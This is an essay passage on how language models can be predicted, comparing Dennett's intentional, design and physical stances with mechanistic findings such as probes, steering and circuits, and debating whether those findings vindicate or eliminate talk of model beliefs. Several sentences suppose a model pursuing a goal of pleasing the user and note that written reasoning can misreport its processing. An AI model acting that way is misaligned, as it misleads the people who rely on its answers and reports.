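# Predicting language models from mental states and from mechanisms

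## Three ways to predict a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one piece at a time by estimating which piece is likely to come next. Developers train these models on large collections of human writing, then train them further to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Anyone who relies on such a model has to predict what it will do. For example, a programmer wants to know whether it will follow an instruction, and a safety tester whether it will behave after release as it did in the test.

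Most people predict what a language model will do in the terms they use for one another, such as what it believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who decides that Google's Gemini model is confused because it thinks the project uses one software tool when it uses another. The programmer then names the right tool in the next prompt. Attributing a mistaken belief to the model is enough for the programmer to work out what to change. An engineer might have predicted the same mistake from the text on which Google trained the model, or from the numbers the model computes while it processes the prompt. Researchers disagree about how these kinds of prediction are related. Some hold that findings about the internal workings of models show that it is correct to describe them as having beliefs, while others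 expect such findings to make those descriptions unnecessary.

### Dennett's three stances

The usual vocabulary for this comparison comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he imagined a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. A player who knows the program can work out the move by following its instructions, provided the machine does not break down. Dennett called this the design stance. It relies on what each part is for and assumes that each part works as intended. The parts can range from routines that generate strategies, to multipliers and dividers, to single transistors.

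A player could also take the physical stance, ignoring what the parts are for. The player would start from the machine's actual physical state and use the laws of nature to trace the electrical energy through it until it prints a reply. Dennett thought this was possible in principle for a working chess computer, but a "pointless and herculean labor". The physical stance is more useful when something breaks, because it takes very little physics to predict that an unplugged or flooded computer will not answer.

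By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict by examining the program. An opponent could still predict the computer's move by working out the best one, given the rules and goals of chess and the computer's information about the board. Dennett called this the intentional stance. The player assumes both that the machine works as designed and that the design is good, so the prediction fails wherever the program has a weakness. Dennett regarded the choice of stance as a practical matter. The same person might take the intentional stance when playing the computer, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it.

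Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out the intentional stance as a method of prediction. The forecaster treats the object as a rational agent and works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. As a working rule, the forecaster assumes it believes all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as a trusted informant who was wrong. The forecaster then predicts that the object will act to further its desires in light of its beliefs, starting from perfect rationality and revising downward as errors turn up. Often the method narrows the options without settling on one. In a typical chess position, for example, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are worth considering.

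### How a language model works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, or single characters such as punctuation marks. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) describes the model itself as a mathematical model of how tokens are distributed in human writing. In next-token training, software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that came next, and adjusts the model's parameters (its stored numbers) to give that token a higher probability. To generate text, the software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again.

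A model that has had only this training is called a base model. It continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Shanahan describes an early remedy, in which the user's question was preceded by a short script of a knowledgeable assistant answering other questions correctly. Developers now rely mainly on post-training, which comes after next-token prediction and trains the model to act as an assistant.

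A language model processes the incoming text through many layers to predict the next token. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and *Tracing Thought in Language Models* explains that each layer reads this list and adds its own output to it. Attention layers carry information from one token's position to another's, while other components work on each position separately. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation.

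An activation with a thousand numbers is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. Some directions in that space stand for something recognizable, such as a city or a positive tone, and researchers call these directions features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the current view that features lie along almost perpendicular directions, so a layer can hold more features than it has units. Williams and colleagues note that researchers also use "feature" for the thing in the text or the world that the direction stands for. Someone who confuses the two meanings can easily go from "this direction responds to mentions of Texas" to "the model has the concept of Texas", which is a further claim.

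One tool researchers use to study activations is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off them. The simplest probe computes w·h + b, where h is the activation and w and b are fitted to labeled examples, and treats a high total as a "yes". Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a probe detects a correlation. It can succeed on information that the model never uses to produce its output.

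Steering comes closer to testing whether the model uses a direction. The researcher adds a chosen direction v to the activation h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength, and looks at how the output changes.

A circuit is a set of connected internal parts that together carry out one computation. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the example of a model that has processed "ABABA". Certain attention components find an earlier "A" and pick up the token that followed it, and the model predicts "B". To find a circuit, researchers choose a task, intervene on the parts to see which ones affect the answer, propose what each of those parts does, and test the proposal with further experiments.

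### One prompt, several forecasts

Suppose that someone gives a model the words "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and wants to know the continuation in advance.

Predicting the answer from the intentional stance takes a few seconds. A model trained on much of the public text in English has often encountered the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, so Dennett's rule assigns it both beliefs. If the forecaster also assumes a desire to complete the sentence truthfully, the rational continuation is "Austin". The assumed desire is the weak point of this prediction. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two lets an observer infer the third. With animals, observers can safely assume a desire to feed, flee, fight or mate. With a language model, they are often unsure of both the desires and the beliefs.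 Post-training suggests which desire to assume, since developers aim for a helpful and honest assistant, but a forecaster who uses it relies on a fact about how the developers made the model.

A forecaster who takes the design stance needs to know the training objective and have some idea of the training text. Shanahan reads the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was" as a question about which words are most likely to follow that sequence in the public body of English text. The same reading works for "Twinkle twinkle" and a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned to, without deciding whether the model has beliefs about nursery rhymes or fictional places. For Dallas it again gives "Austin". But if hardly anyone has written that exact sentence, the forecaster must also assume that the model can combine what it learned from separate sentences about Dallas and about Texas, which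 the training objective alone does not guarantee.

Predicting a model's answer from the physical stance would require knowing the electrical state of every chip involved. Nobody predicts answers this way, although an operator may well predict from an overheating server that the model won't answer. Anyone who has the parameters can instead, more easily, run a second copy of the model on the same prompt, with the same settings for its random choices, and read the result.

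Another way to predict a language model is to use the computations inside the trained network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced such computations in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, a feature for Dallas leads to one for Texas, which combines with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

It is unclear which of Dennett's stances this mechanistic account belongs to. People wrote the chess computer's program, so anyone who knew its design also knew, more or less, the steps the machine carried out. This isn't true of a language model. Sharkey and colleagues say that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result. A design-level account therefore draws on the training objective, the data and the architecture, while a mechanistic account draws on what the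 trained network computes. The forum essay *Making the “stance” explicit* places explanations in terms of firing neurons under the physical stance. Dennett's own example of an alarm clock suggests the design stance instead, since he counted a description of the clock's gears as a more detailed design description so long as it left out what the gears were made of. A circuit likewise stays the same whichever chips run the model. The choice of label matters less than the difference in evidence, because a person can know everything about how a model was trained without knowing anything about its circuits.

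All these forecasts agree on "Austin", so this prompt cannot show which method is better, but other cases could. If most of the training text repeats a popular error, a forecaster who assigned the model true beliefs and a desire for truth will expect the correct answer, while one who reasons from next-token training will expect a base model to repeat the error. If a researcher replaces the Texas feature with one for California, someone who knows the circuit can forecast "Sacramento".

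### Predicting, explaining and being true

People arguing about these methods often confuse three questions: which description predicts better, which one explains, and which one is true. The first two differ because the second copy of the model predicts the output exactly without explaining any of it.

Dennett made a similar point about the intentional stance in 1971. He expected that if someone asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. The prediction is safe because mathematicians can multiply and want to get the answer right. It would be just as safe for Martians who could understand the question, so its success reveals nothing about how a mathematician's brain does arithmetic. Dennett compared the assumption of rationality to a loan of intelligence, which a theorist must eventually repay by finding the mechanism that produces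 the intelligent behavior.

According to Williams and colleagues, mechanistic accounts are useful mainly because they identify the parts responsible for a behavior, which indicates how someone might change it. But a good explanation can still predict poorly. Sharkey and colleagues cite work suggesting that a circuit may closely match a model's average performance on a task and still approximate the model badly on individual inputs.

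Whether a model truly has beliefs depends partly on what a belief is. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) defines interpretationism, roughly, as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behavior well. For an interpretationist, predictive success largely settles whether the model has beliefs. Dennett moved toward this view. His 1971 definition left open whether the chess computer really had beliefs, but by 1981 he held that any system whose behavior the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense, because the stance picks out a real pattern in that behavior. Philosophers who think a belief requires an internal state that represents what the system believes would want to examine the model's internal states first. Paul Churchland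 argued that talk of belief may be a false theory even of human beings.

Shanahan, writing about the simple question-answering systems of 2022, accepted the everyday remark that such a system "knew" which country lies south of Rwanda, but denied that it really knew, because it had no way to check its words against the world. No score for predictive accuracy could answer that objection. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether an assigned belief helps an observer predict a model, and sets aside whether interpretationism is correct.

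### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To find out which method predicts better, an experimenter has to test the methods on the same behavior, described in the same detail. The intentional stance often predicts the gist of a behavior but not the details. In Dennett's example, an observer may be confident that a politician will side with the unions against her party but have no idea what her exact words will be. A circuit may instead give the probability of a single token. An experimenter who scored one method on the gist and the other on the exact token would learn little about either.

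The forecast must also come before the result, because a forecaster who has seen the result can choose an explanation to fit it. Dennett gives the example of a lectern described as a rational agent that believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. The lectern does stay put, but the belief and desire were chosen to match what everyone already knew it would do. When a prediction about a person fails, observers also tend to revise the information or goals they assigned before they doubt the person's rationality. A careless forecaster can defend any claim about a model's beliefs in this way, and can just as easily name an internal part to fit the answer after seeing it. Smolin and Wilder guard against this by inferring a belief from some of a model's responses and using it to predict others that they have held back.

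Many studies score such forecasts with AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe scores seven answers by how likely each is to be wrong, and three are wrong and four are right. There are twelve ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. If the probe gives the wrong answer the higher score in nine of those pairs, its AUROC is 0.75.

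Finally, the comparison has to include the effort and information each prediction requires. Dennett imagined a contest between an ordinary Earthling and a Martian with a complete command of physics. Both observe a woman take a telephone call from her husband, who says he is bringing his boss home to dinner and will pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that within the hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to calculate a huge number of physical interactions to reach it, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away.

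To use a probe on a language model, researchers need access to its activations and a set of labeled examples. Tracing a circuit has usually taken them a good deal of manual work. A forecaster using the intentional stance needs only the prompt and knowledge of its subject. Someone who does not know the capital of Texas can predict that the model will name the right city, but not which city that will be.

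## Arguments that internal findings could confirm belief talk

A forecaster who assumes that a model believes Austin is the capital of Texas may correctly predict that it will answer "Austin" even if it has no such belief. Researchers can examine the inside of a model far more thoroughly than that of a person, so they might hope to find out there whether it has the belief. The vindication claim is that findings from inside a model show that it has beliefs, or at least that it is correct to describe it as having them. Such findings must meet a different test under each theory of belief.

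### Inner states as the explanation of success

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued from the success of belief talk to the existence of inner states. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he imagined a stranger telephoning from Arizona to ask whether he would lecture there the following Tuesday. Fodor replies that he will be on the three o'clock flight, and the stranger meets him at the airport, knowing when to come only from their short call. Fodor thought the best explanation of such successes is that ordinary psychology is roughly true. On this view, people have inner states that are about something, can be true or false, and cause behavior in the ways that ordinary psychology describes. Fodor also held that thinking works on sentence-like symbols in the head, so that a particular belief involves a particular inner structure.

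On this view, a researcher would look inside a language model for a state that has the content that Austin is the capital of Texas and contributes to the answer whenever that fact matters. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes how to test for something close to this. Two small networks might both complete prompts about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin". One has memorized each prompt with its answer, while the other passes every prompt about the Eiffel Tower through a shared internal factor. Their answers may be identical, but altering the shared factor changes every answer about the Eiffel Tower, while altering one memorized pair changes only one answer. Budding follows the philosopher Martin Davies in calling the shared structure tacit knowledge, and leaves open whether it is knowledge in any fuller sense.

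*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses a study in which researchers edited a middle layer of a language model to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which memorizing a single sentence would not explain. But when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it did not answer "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome could normally complete that sentence too, so the edit seems to have changed something broader than a memorized sentence but narrower than a belief in Fodor's sense.

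Fodor's inference is also weaker for language models than for people, because developers train models on text by people who have beliefs. A program that reproduced such text well enough would be predictable in terms of belief whatever went on inside it. Finding the inner states would therefore considerably strengthen the case that models have beliefs. By the same reasoning, a thorough search that failed to find those states would suggest that belief talk about models is false, even if it had been useful.

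### Patterns that need no matching part

Dennett rejected the demand for a matching inner part. His *Real Patterns* (1991) uses six frames of black and white dots, each with ten rows of ninety. A program prints alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots along each row, so a frame without noise would show five black squares with white squares between them. The program flips some dots at random, from 1% in the cleanest frame to 50% in the noisiest. The squares remain visible in most frames, although many dots are the wrong color.

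Dennett's test for whether the pattern is real is whether it allows a description of the frame that is shorter than a dot-by-dot copy. A copy takes 900 bits, one for each dot. The alternative is to state the rule for the squares and then specify which dots break it. If the program flips a proportion p of the dots, information theory gives the lowest average cost of specifying the exceptions as

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

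bits per dot. At 1% noise this comes to about 73 bits for the whole frame, at 10% to about 422, and at 25% to about 730. Stating the rule itself adds only a little. The pattern is therefore real even in a frame where a quarter of the dots violate it. At 50% the exceptions alone cost 900 bits, nothing is saved, and the pattern has gone. Dennett added that two observers might pick out different patterns in the same data, one simpler and one more accurate, and that both could do well by betting on them. He did not think there had to be a further fact about which observer was right.

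By this test, a model's belief that Austin is the capital of Texas is real if attributing it to the model describes what the model does more briefly than listing its outputs, even if an occasional prompt produces "Houston". The test does not depend on how the dots were produced. A program that printed the same frame from a stored list would produce squares that were just as real, so failing to find a matching state inside the model would not show that the belief was missing.

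Internal findings can still matter on this view because they help show how far the pattern extends. Dennett treated each frame as a window on a longer strip of data. An observer who discovers that the printer follows the alternating rule has good reason to expect another black square beyond the edge, while one who discovers a stored list of 900 dots does not. Similarly, Budding's two networks agree on familiar prompts but might give different answers when someone rewords the question. Evidence of pure memorization would therefore give reason to doubt that the intentional stance predicts the model's behavior widely enough to make it a believer.

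### Logging a system's attitudes

The philosopher David Chalmers wants to use a system's internal mechanisms to work out what it believes and wants. He calls this propositional interpretability, which means interpreting a system's mechanisms and behavior in terms of propositional attitudes. These are attitudes, such as belief or desire, toward a proposition, such as that it is hot outside. Finding the concepts active in a model is not enough, because features for "kill" and "humans" might both be active whether the model represents an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Finding the proposition is not enough either, because a model that represents a group of people as often being denied loans might believe that this happens or have it as a goal.

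Chalmers's long-term aim is a thought log, a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. In his simplest example, a chess program's log lists the goal of winning, a judgment with 0.8 confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. The idea comes from a problem the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974, which was to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means from all the physical facts about him. Chalmers considers this a practical problem for models because researchers have nearly all the computational facts about them, whereas nobody has all the physical facts about a person.

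Inferring attitudes from those facts requires a theory of what gives an inner state its content. Most theories are based on information, use, or both. Under information principles, a state represents cats if it occurs when cats are present, and under use principles, if it leads to behavior directed at cats. Probes mainly provide evidence about information, and steering provides evidence about use.

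Chalmers grants that no existing method comes close to a full log:

- Causal tracing, which damages a model's activations and restores them piece by piece to see which ones bring back an answer, handles one fact at a time, and the researcher has to choose the fact in advance.
- Researchers have to train a separate probe for each proposition, and it is unclear how to extend the method from beliefs to goals.
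- Sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express an activation as a few active features out of millions, produce an open-ended list, but mostly a list of concepts.
- A model's written reasoning already comes in sentences, but it is often an inaccurate or incomplete record of the processing behind the answer.

A log of a system's beliefs also faces difficulties in principle. A system that believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it, so a complete log may be impossible. No one has a complete theory of content. On the most popular theories, content depends partly on a system's surroundings. For example, a person's word "water" refers to H₂O, but on a planet with a different liquid that looks identical, the same word would refer to that liquid. Chalmers suggests that a log could often use a description such as "the clear liquid around here" instead.

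Even a complete log of a model's attitudes would not fully vindicate talk of its beliefs. Chalmers allows the log to record "generalized" attitudes, which do not require a mind, to avoid the dispute over whether AI systems have one. Even a thermostat has such attitudes, since it represents the current temperature and has a target temperature. A skeptic could therefore accept every entry in the log and still deny that the model believes anything. Chalmers leaves genuine belief to a further project, and suspects that the dispute is partly about words because "belief" covers several different notions. He also concedes that an algorithmic explanation will often predict better than one in terms of attitudes, which critics could use to argue that the mental description is redundant. He replies that attitudes supply reasons and generalizations that people can follow.

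Other philosophers disagree about whether to start with internal mechanisms. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, calls the purely behavioral method wrongheaded and favors studying inner mechanisms. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply in effect that matching features and circuits to beliefs and desires is too fragile unless it is also tied to behavior. Chalmers's use principle supports part of their case, since nobody could identify a state as a desire without knowing what it leads the system to do.

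### Representation without settled action

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) split the question in their title, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, into whether language models represent the world and whether they have the dispositions to act that belief and desire require. They answer yes to the first and call the evidence on the second inconclusive.

Goldstein and Levinstein's main example of representation is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Informational theories require inner states to carry information about the world, and probes could read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of only 1.7%. Causal theories require those states to affect behavior. When the researchers edited the activations for a square, the model's predicted moves changed to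 suit the altered board. Structural theories require relations among the inner states to mirror relations in the world. For these, Goldstein and Levinstein's example is GPT-3, an early OpenAI model trained only on text. Given the numerical color codes for some reds, it could work out codes for blues, which suggests it had learned how the colors are related.

Teleosemantic theories, the last group, hold that a state represents what it was selected to track. Toads have states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and evolution favored those states because they helped toads catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a similar kind of selection, because it keeps the settings that reduce prediction error. Unlike mutations, training adjustments are not random, but Goldstein and Levinstein do not think this difference matters.

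This is the least secure of their four results. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that next-token training selects states for predicting text, which is not obviously the same as selecting them for tracking the world. They cite an argument that post-training can select states for tracking the world where it rewards factually accurate answers. If that is right, a base model and the assistant built from it could differ in whether their states are about the world, even where their activations look similar.

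Millière and Buckner also describe a test that bears on belief. A belief can be false, so a state that represents something must be able to misrepresent it. Suppose a model follows a singular subject with a plural verb. If a probe reads "plural" from the activation, and changing that activation to "singular" corrects the verb, then a false internal representation probably caused the mistake. A researcher could use the same method on a model that answers "Houston" to the Texas prompt. A state that represents Houston as the capital would suggest a false belief, while one that represents Austin as the capital would suggest that the error arose between that state and the output.

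Representation alone does not amount to belief, and Goldstein and Levinstein admit that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of these conditions to some degree. They quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. A believer in this sense has to pursue goals with some consistency. Software agents built on language models are evidence that some models do this, because they break a programming task into steps, run tests and revise the plan when a test fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that users set the agents' goals, that each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and that training seems to leave a patchwork of tendencies that depend on the prompt. The first two points are not very strong, because employees also pursue goals that others have set, and the software around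 a model can save notes between sessions.

The more serious problem is that a slight change of wording can make a model behave quite differently. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might lie behind the varying answers. Either reply could be used to explain away any result, but both can be made testable. If each conversation creates a separate agent, answers should at least be consistent within a conversation. If the model is trying to please, its answers should move toward what the user seems to want and stay the same when a change of wording gives no hint of that. Internal evidence would help test the second reply, because a researcher could check whether the model represents one answer throughout while giving several. That check alone would not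 establish belief. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein, for example, require a belief-like state to be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used by the model.

### Levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, write about understanding instead of belief, and tie three kinds of it to three levels of organization inside a model. They tie conceptual understanding to features. For example, one feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and when researchers amplified it, the model brought every conversation back to the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz tie state-of-the-world understanding to links between features, such as learned weights that map the direction for the bridge to one for being in San Francisco, and to representations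 that the model updates as things change, such as Othello-GPT's representation of the board.

Principled understanding comes with circuits that carry out a general rule. The clearest case is a small model that researchers trained on addition modulo 113, in which totals wrap around after 112 as hours do on a clock. For example, 55 + 71 makes 126, which wraps around to 13. The model first memorized its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it was almost always right on sums it had not seen. The researchers found that it had come to treat each number a as an angle of 360a/113 degrees and to add angles with trigonometric formulas such as

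cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Because angles repeat after a full turn, the wrapping around takes care of itself.

State-of-the-world understanding is the closest of the three levels to belief, because a link that places the bridge in San Francisco can be true or false, while a concept of the bridge alone cannot. Circuits matter because a model that has found a general rule should keep giving sensible answers in new cases, as Dennett's test requires of a believer.

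Beckmann and Queloz also report that large models tend to solve a problem with several mechanisms at once, which poses a difficulty for Fodor. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 uses at least two pathways. One responds to "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, including football. The other responds to the name, promotes basketball and suppresses the alternatives. The answer depends on their combined effect, so it is hard to say which part would be the belief that Jordan plays basketball. Even Othello-GPT's representation of the board seems to rest on many local rules, some of which apply only when a player has just used a particular square. Beckmann and Queloz do not think this rules out understanding. People have limited working memory and have to look for a few simple principles, whereas a model can use thousands of crude ones. They conclude that researchers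 should stop asking whether models understand and instead develop concepts that fit how models work. If they are right, mechanisms show that something in models plays part of the role of belief, but not whether "belief" is a good name for it.

### Starting from what people say models do

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) think it is a mistake to begin with mechanisms. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their thesis that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans". They use the term "Just an X" fallacy for arguments that a system cannot think because it is just a next-token predictor, or just something similar.

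Millière and Buckner set out the positive argument, which starts from people's ability to recognize when someone has answered a question. By the same everyday standards, people find that ChatGPT answers questions. Answering a question makes sense as an act only if the one who answers has beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies saying that ChatGPT answers questions also justifies saying that it has them. No step in this argument involves activations or circuits, so on this approach mechanistic results are not necessary for finding mental states. They would not be sufficient either, because a description of what the parts compute does not establish whether the whole system is answering a question.

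Mechanistic results can undermine the justification for attributing a belief, even though people were justified in attributing beliefs without them long before anyone knew about neurons. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each remark in a vast database of possible exchanges. Anyone talking to it would say that it answered questions, but many would retract this after learning about the database. Cappelen and Dever describe their approach as evidential, and other kinds of evidence can outweigh evidence from conversation. Real models do not work like Block's machine, but anyone who cites this difference to defend attributing beliefs to them is relying on facts about how they work.

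The step from answering questions to having beliefs is harder to defend. A railway departure board answers the question of when the next train leaves, and nobody credits it with beliefs. Cappelen and Dever can say that people speak loosely of the board and literally of ChatGPT, but the way people talk will not settle the matter, because Shanahan's objection already allowed for everyday talk of what a system "knew". Also, if one answer is evidence for a whole network of beliefs, then contradictory answers to the same question in different words are evidence against it. Cappelen and Dever respond to examples of model failure by saying that people make similar mistakes. This is a good reply to occasional errors, but a weaker one to unstable answers, where the model may have no settled view for an error to depart from.

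The argument that internal findings are not sufficient to establish belief is right about the findings researchers have now. One probe or one circuit shows at most that a model represents something, as a thermostat does. The argument is less convincing as a claim about what findings about mechanisms could ever show. If Chalmers is right, a complete theory of content, together with all the computational facts and the relevant facts about the environment, would determine a system's attitudes.

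### Which findings would count

The table applies each view to the belief that Austin is the capital of Texas.

| View | For the belief | Against the belief | Leaves the matter open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fodor | One state with this content, which shapes answers to many different questions about Texas | A separate mechanism for each wording, with nothing in common | Correct answers alone |
| Dennett | The belief predicts behavior over a wide range of new prompts | Predictions that do no better than a list of past answers | Failure to find a matching inner part |
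| Chalmers | A state that carries this information and guides action as a belief would | Signs that the state is a goal or a supposition | Active features for "Austin" and "Texas" |
| Goldstein and Levinstein | A representation of the fact, along with stable action that relies on it | Behavior that shifts with irrelevant wording | A successful probe, even with a successful intervention |
| Beckmann and Queloz, on understanding | Learned links from Texas to Austin that the model uses | Recall of word sequences without such links | Several mechanisms working at once |
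| Cappelen and Dever | The model answers questions about Texas, by everyday standards | Evidence that it was not really answering | A description of its low-level computation |

Suppose researchers find that a model names Austin as the capital of Texas through dozens of small, unrelated mechanisms, yet answers consistently however they phrase the question and correctly plans a trip to the state capital. Fodor would have to say that the model lacks the belief that Austin is the capital, while Dennett would say that it has it. No further experiment on the model would settle their disagreement, because they already accept the same results.

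## Arguments that mechanisms will replace mental vocabulary

Eliminativists expect to deny beliefs far more widely than Fodor would. They claim that mechanistic accounts will make mental vocabulary for models unnecessary, or show that statements using it are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives three examples that help separate these outcomes. Physicists still said that light exists after learning that it is a form of electromagnetic radiation, but doctors stopped believing in demons after learning about schizophrenia and Tourette's syndrome. Botanists have no use for the category "weed", because it depends on what gardeners want, yet weeds are real plants. Statements about what a model believes are false if "belief" is like "demon", but if it is like "weed", they may be true and still of little use to science.

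### A theory that stopped improving

The best-known case for elimination is about people. Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, treated everyday talk of beliefs and desires as a theory, usually called folk psychology. One of its laws is that someone who believes p, and believes that if p then q, will also believe q unless something confuses or distracts them. Churchland compared this to the gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature through arithmetic in much the same way as folk psychology relates attitudes through logic. And a theory can be false even when everyone finds it obvious. His argument can be set out in five steps:

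1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory of what causes behavior.
2. It explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory, learning, or how a player catches a fly ball on the run.
3. It has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks.
4. Its categories show no sign of fitting in with neuroscience and the rest of physical science.
5. Therefore it is a serious candidate for outright replacement, and beliefs and desires may not exist.

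Churchland claimed in 1981 to have shown only that folk psychology might be replaced. Critics replied that a theory can leave much unexplained without being false, and that folk psychology has inspired productive research in scientific psychology. They also argued that it predicts people's behavior well. Churchland answered that a familiar theory tends to look successful until a rival arrives, because people overlook its failures.

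The second step applies best to language models. Belief talk doesn't explain how training turns random numbers into a working model, and Churchland gave a general reason to expect this when he argued that learning cannot fundamentally consist of storing and manipulating propositions, because a creature first has to learn how to do that. The third step is weaker, since people have been applying folk psychology to chatbots for only a few years and may still improve it for that purpose. The fourth is an open question that researchers can investigate directly by comparing a model's features and circuits with the beliefs people attribute to it.

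Many philosophers defended folk psychology by appealing to functionalism, the view that a state is a belief because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. Churchland replied that this kind of defense could rescue any theory, however bad, and used alchemy as an example. Alchemists explained why metals shine, and why they melt when heated, by a spirit called mercury. Even after chemistry arrived, an alchemist could have said that "having the spirit of mercury" was a functional state, defined as the disposition to shine, melt and so on.

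The same objection applies to anyone who defines a model's belief as whatever makes the model answer as a believer would. The objection succeeds if the definition only relabels behavior already observed. But some functional descriptions also predict new behavior, as Dennett's test requires. If those predictions regularly come true, the comparison with alchemy is unfair.

### The charge of self-refutation

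A popular objection is that eliminativists contradict themselves. According to this objection, a person must believe something to assert it sincerely. Churchland asserts that there are no beliefs, so he must believe that there are none, which means at least one belief exists.

Paul Churchland replied that the first premise belongs to the theory under dispute. Eliminativists think that assertion, like everything else people explain with beliefs, works in some other way. He borrowed a parallel from Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, someone might have argued that a person who denies the existence of vital spirit must lack it, and so must be dead and unable to say anything meaningful. That argument assumes that life requires vital spirit, which the speaker denies.

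This answer shows that eliminativism is not contradictory, but the eliminativist still needs another account of what assertion is. Paul Boghossian raised a harder version of the problem by arguing that reasons to deny that thoughts have content are equally reasons to deny that sentences have it, which makes it hard to say that folk psychology is false. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey replied that eliminativists would need a new theory of language, and that this makes eliminativism implausible but not incoherent.

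None of this is a problem for someone who denies beliefs only to language models, since a person can believe without contradiction that a chatbot has no beliefs. The charge of contradiction applies only if the argument against the chatbot's beliefs would work equally well against human beliefs, as some of the arguments below would.

### Beliefs that can come and go one at a time

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) based an argument on small neural networks. They began with three common-sense requirements for a belief, which they collectively called propositional modularity. A belief has content, it can cause behavior and other beliefs, and it is a distinct state that someone can gain or lose on its own. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

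Separate mental states can also have separate effects. Suppose Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, so he concludes that the butler is lying. Common sense assumes there is a fact about whether Clouseau reached this conclusion from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, even though either belief would have been enough.

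Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network, Network A, to judge sixteen statements such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). They coded each statement as sixteen zeros and ones, eight for the subject and eight for the rest. These numbers fed into four hidden units, which fed into a single output unit. Each unit computes

a = f(w·x + b),

where x is the list of numbers coming in, w the strengths of the connections, b a bias that the unit adds, and f a function that keeps the result within a fixed range. Training adjusted the strengths and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one.

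No distinct part of Network A stores the statement that dogs have fur. The network has 64 connections from the inputs to the hidden units and four more to the output, and many of them contribute to every answer. Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same sixteen statements plus "Fish have eggs". Many of its connection strengths differed from those in Network A, and no particular difference corresponded to the added statement. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, but their connection strengths and biases share no feature that would define a class of networks storing it.

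Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like this, the word "belief" refers to nothing in people. They deliberately left open whether human memory does work this way. They also limited the claim to networks that serve as theories of thinking itself. A network that only showed how the brain stores separate beliefs would not be evidence against the existence of beliefs.

Three of the objections they discussed accept the demand for separate states and try to find them:

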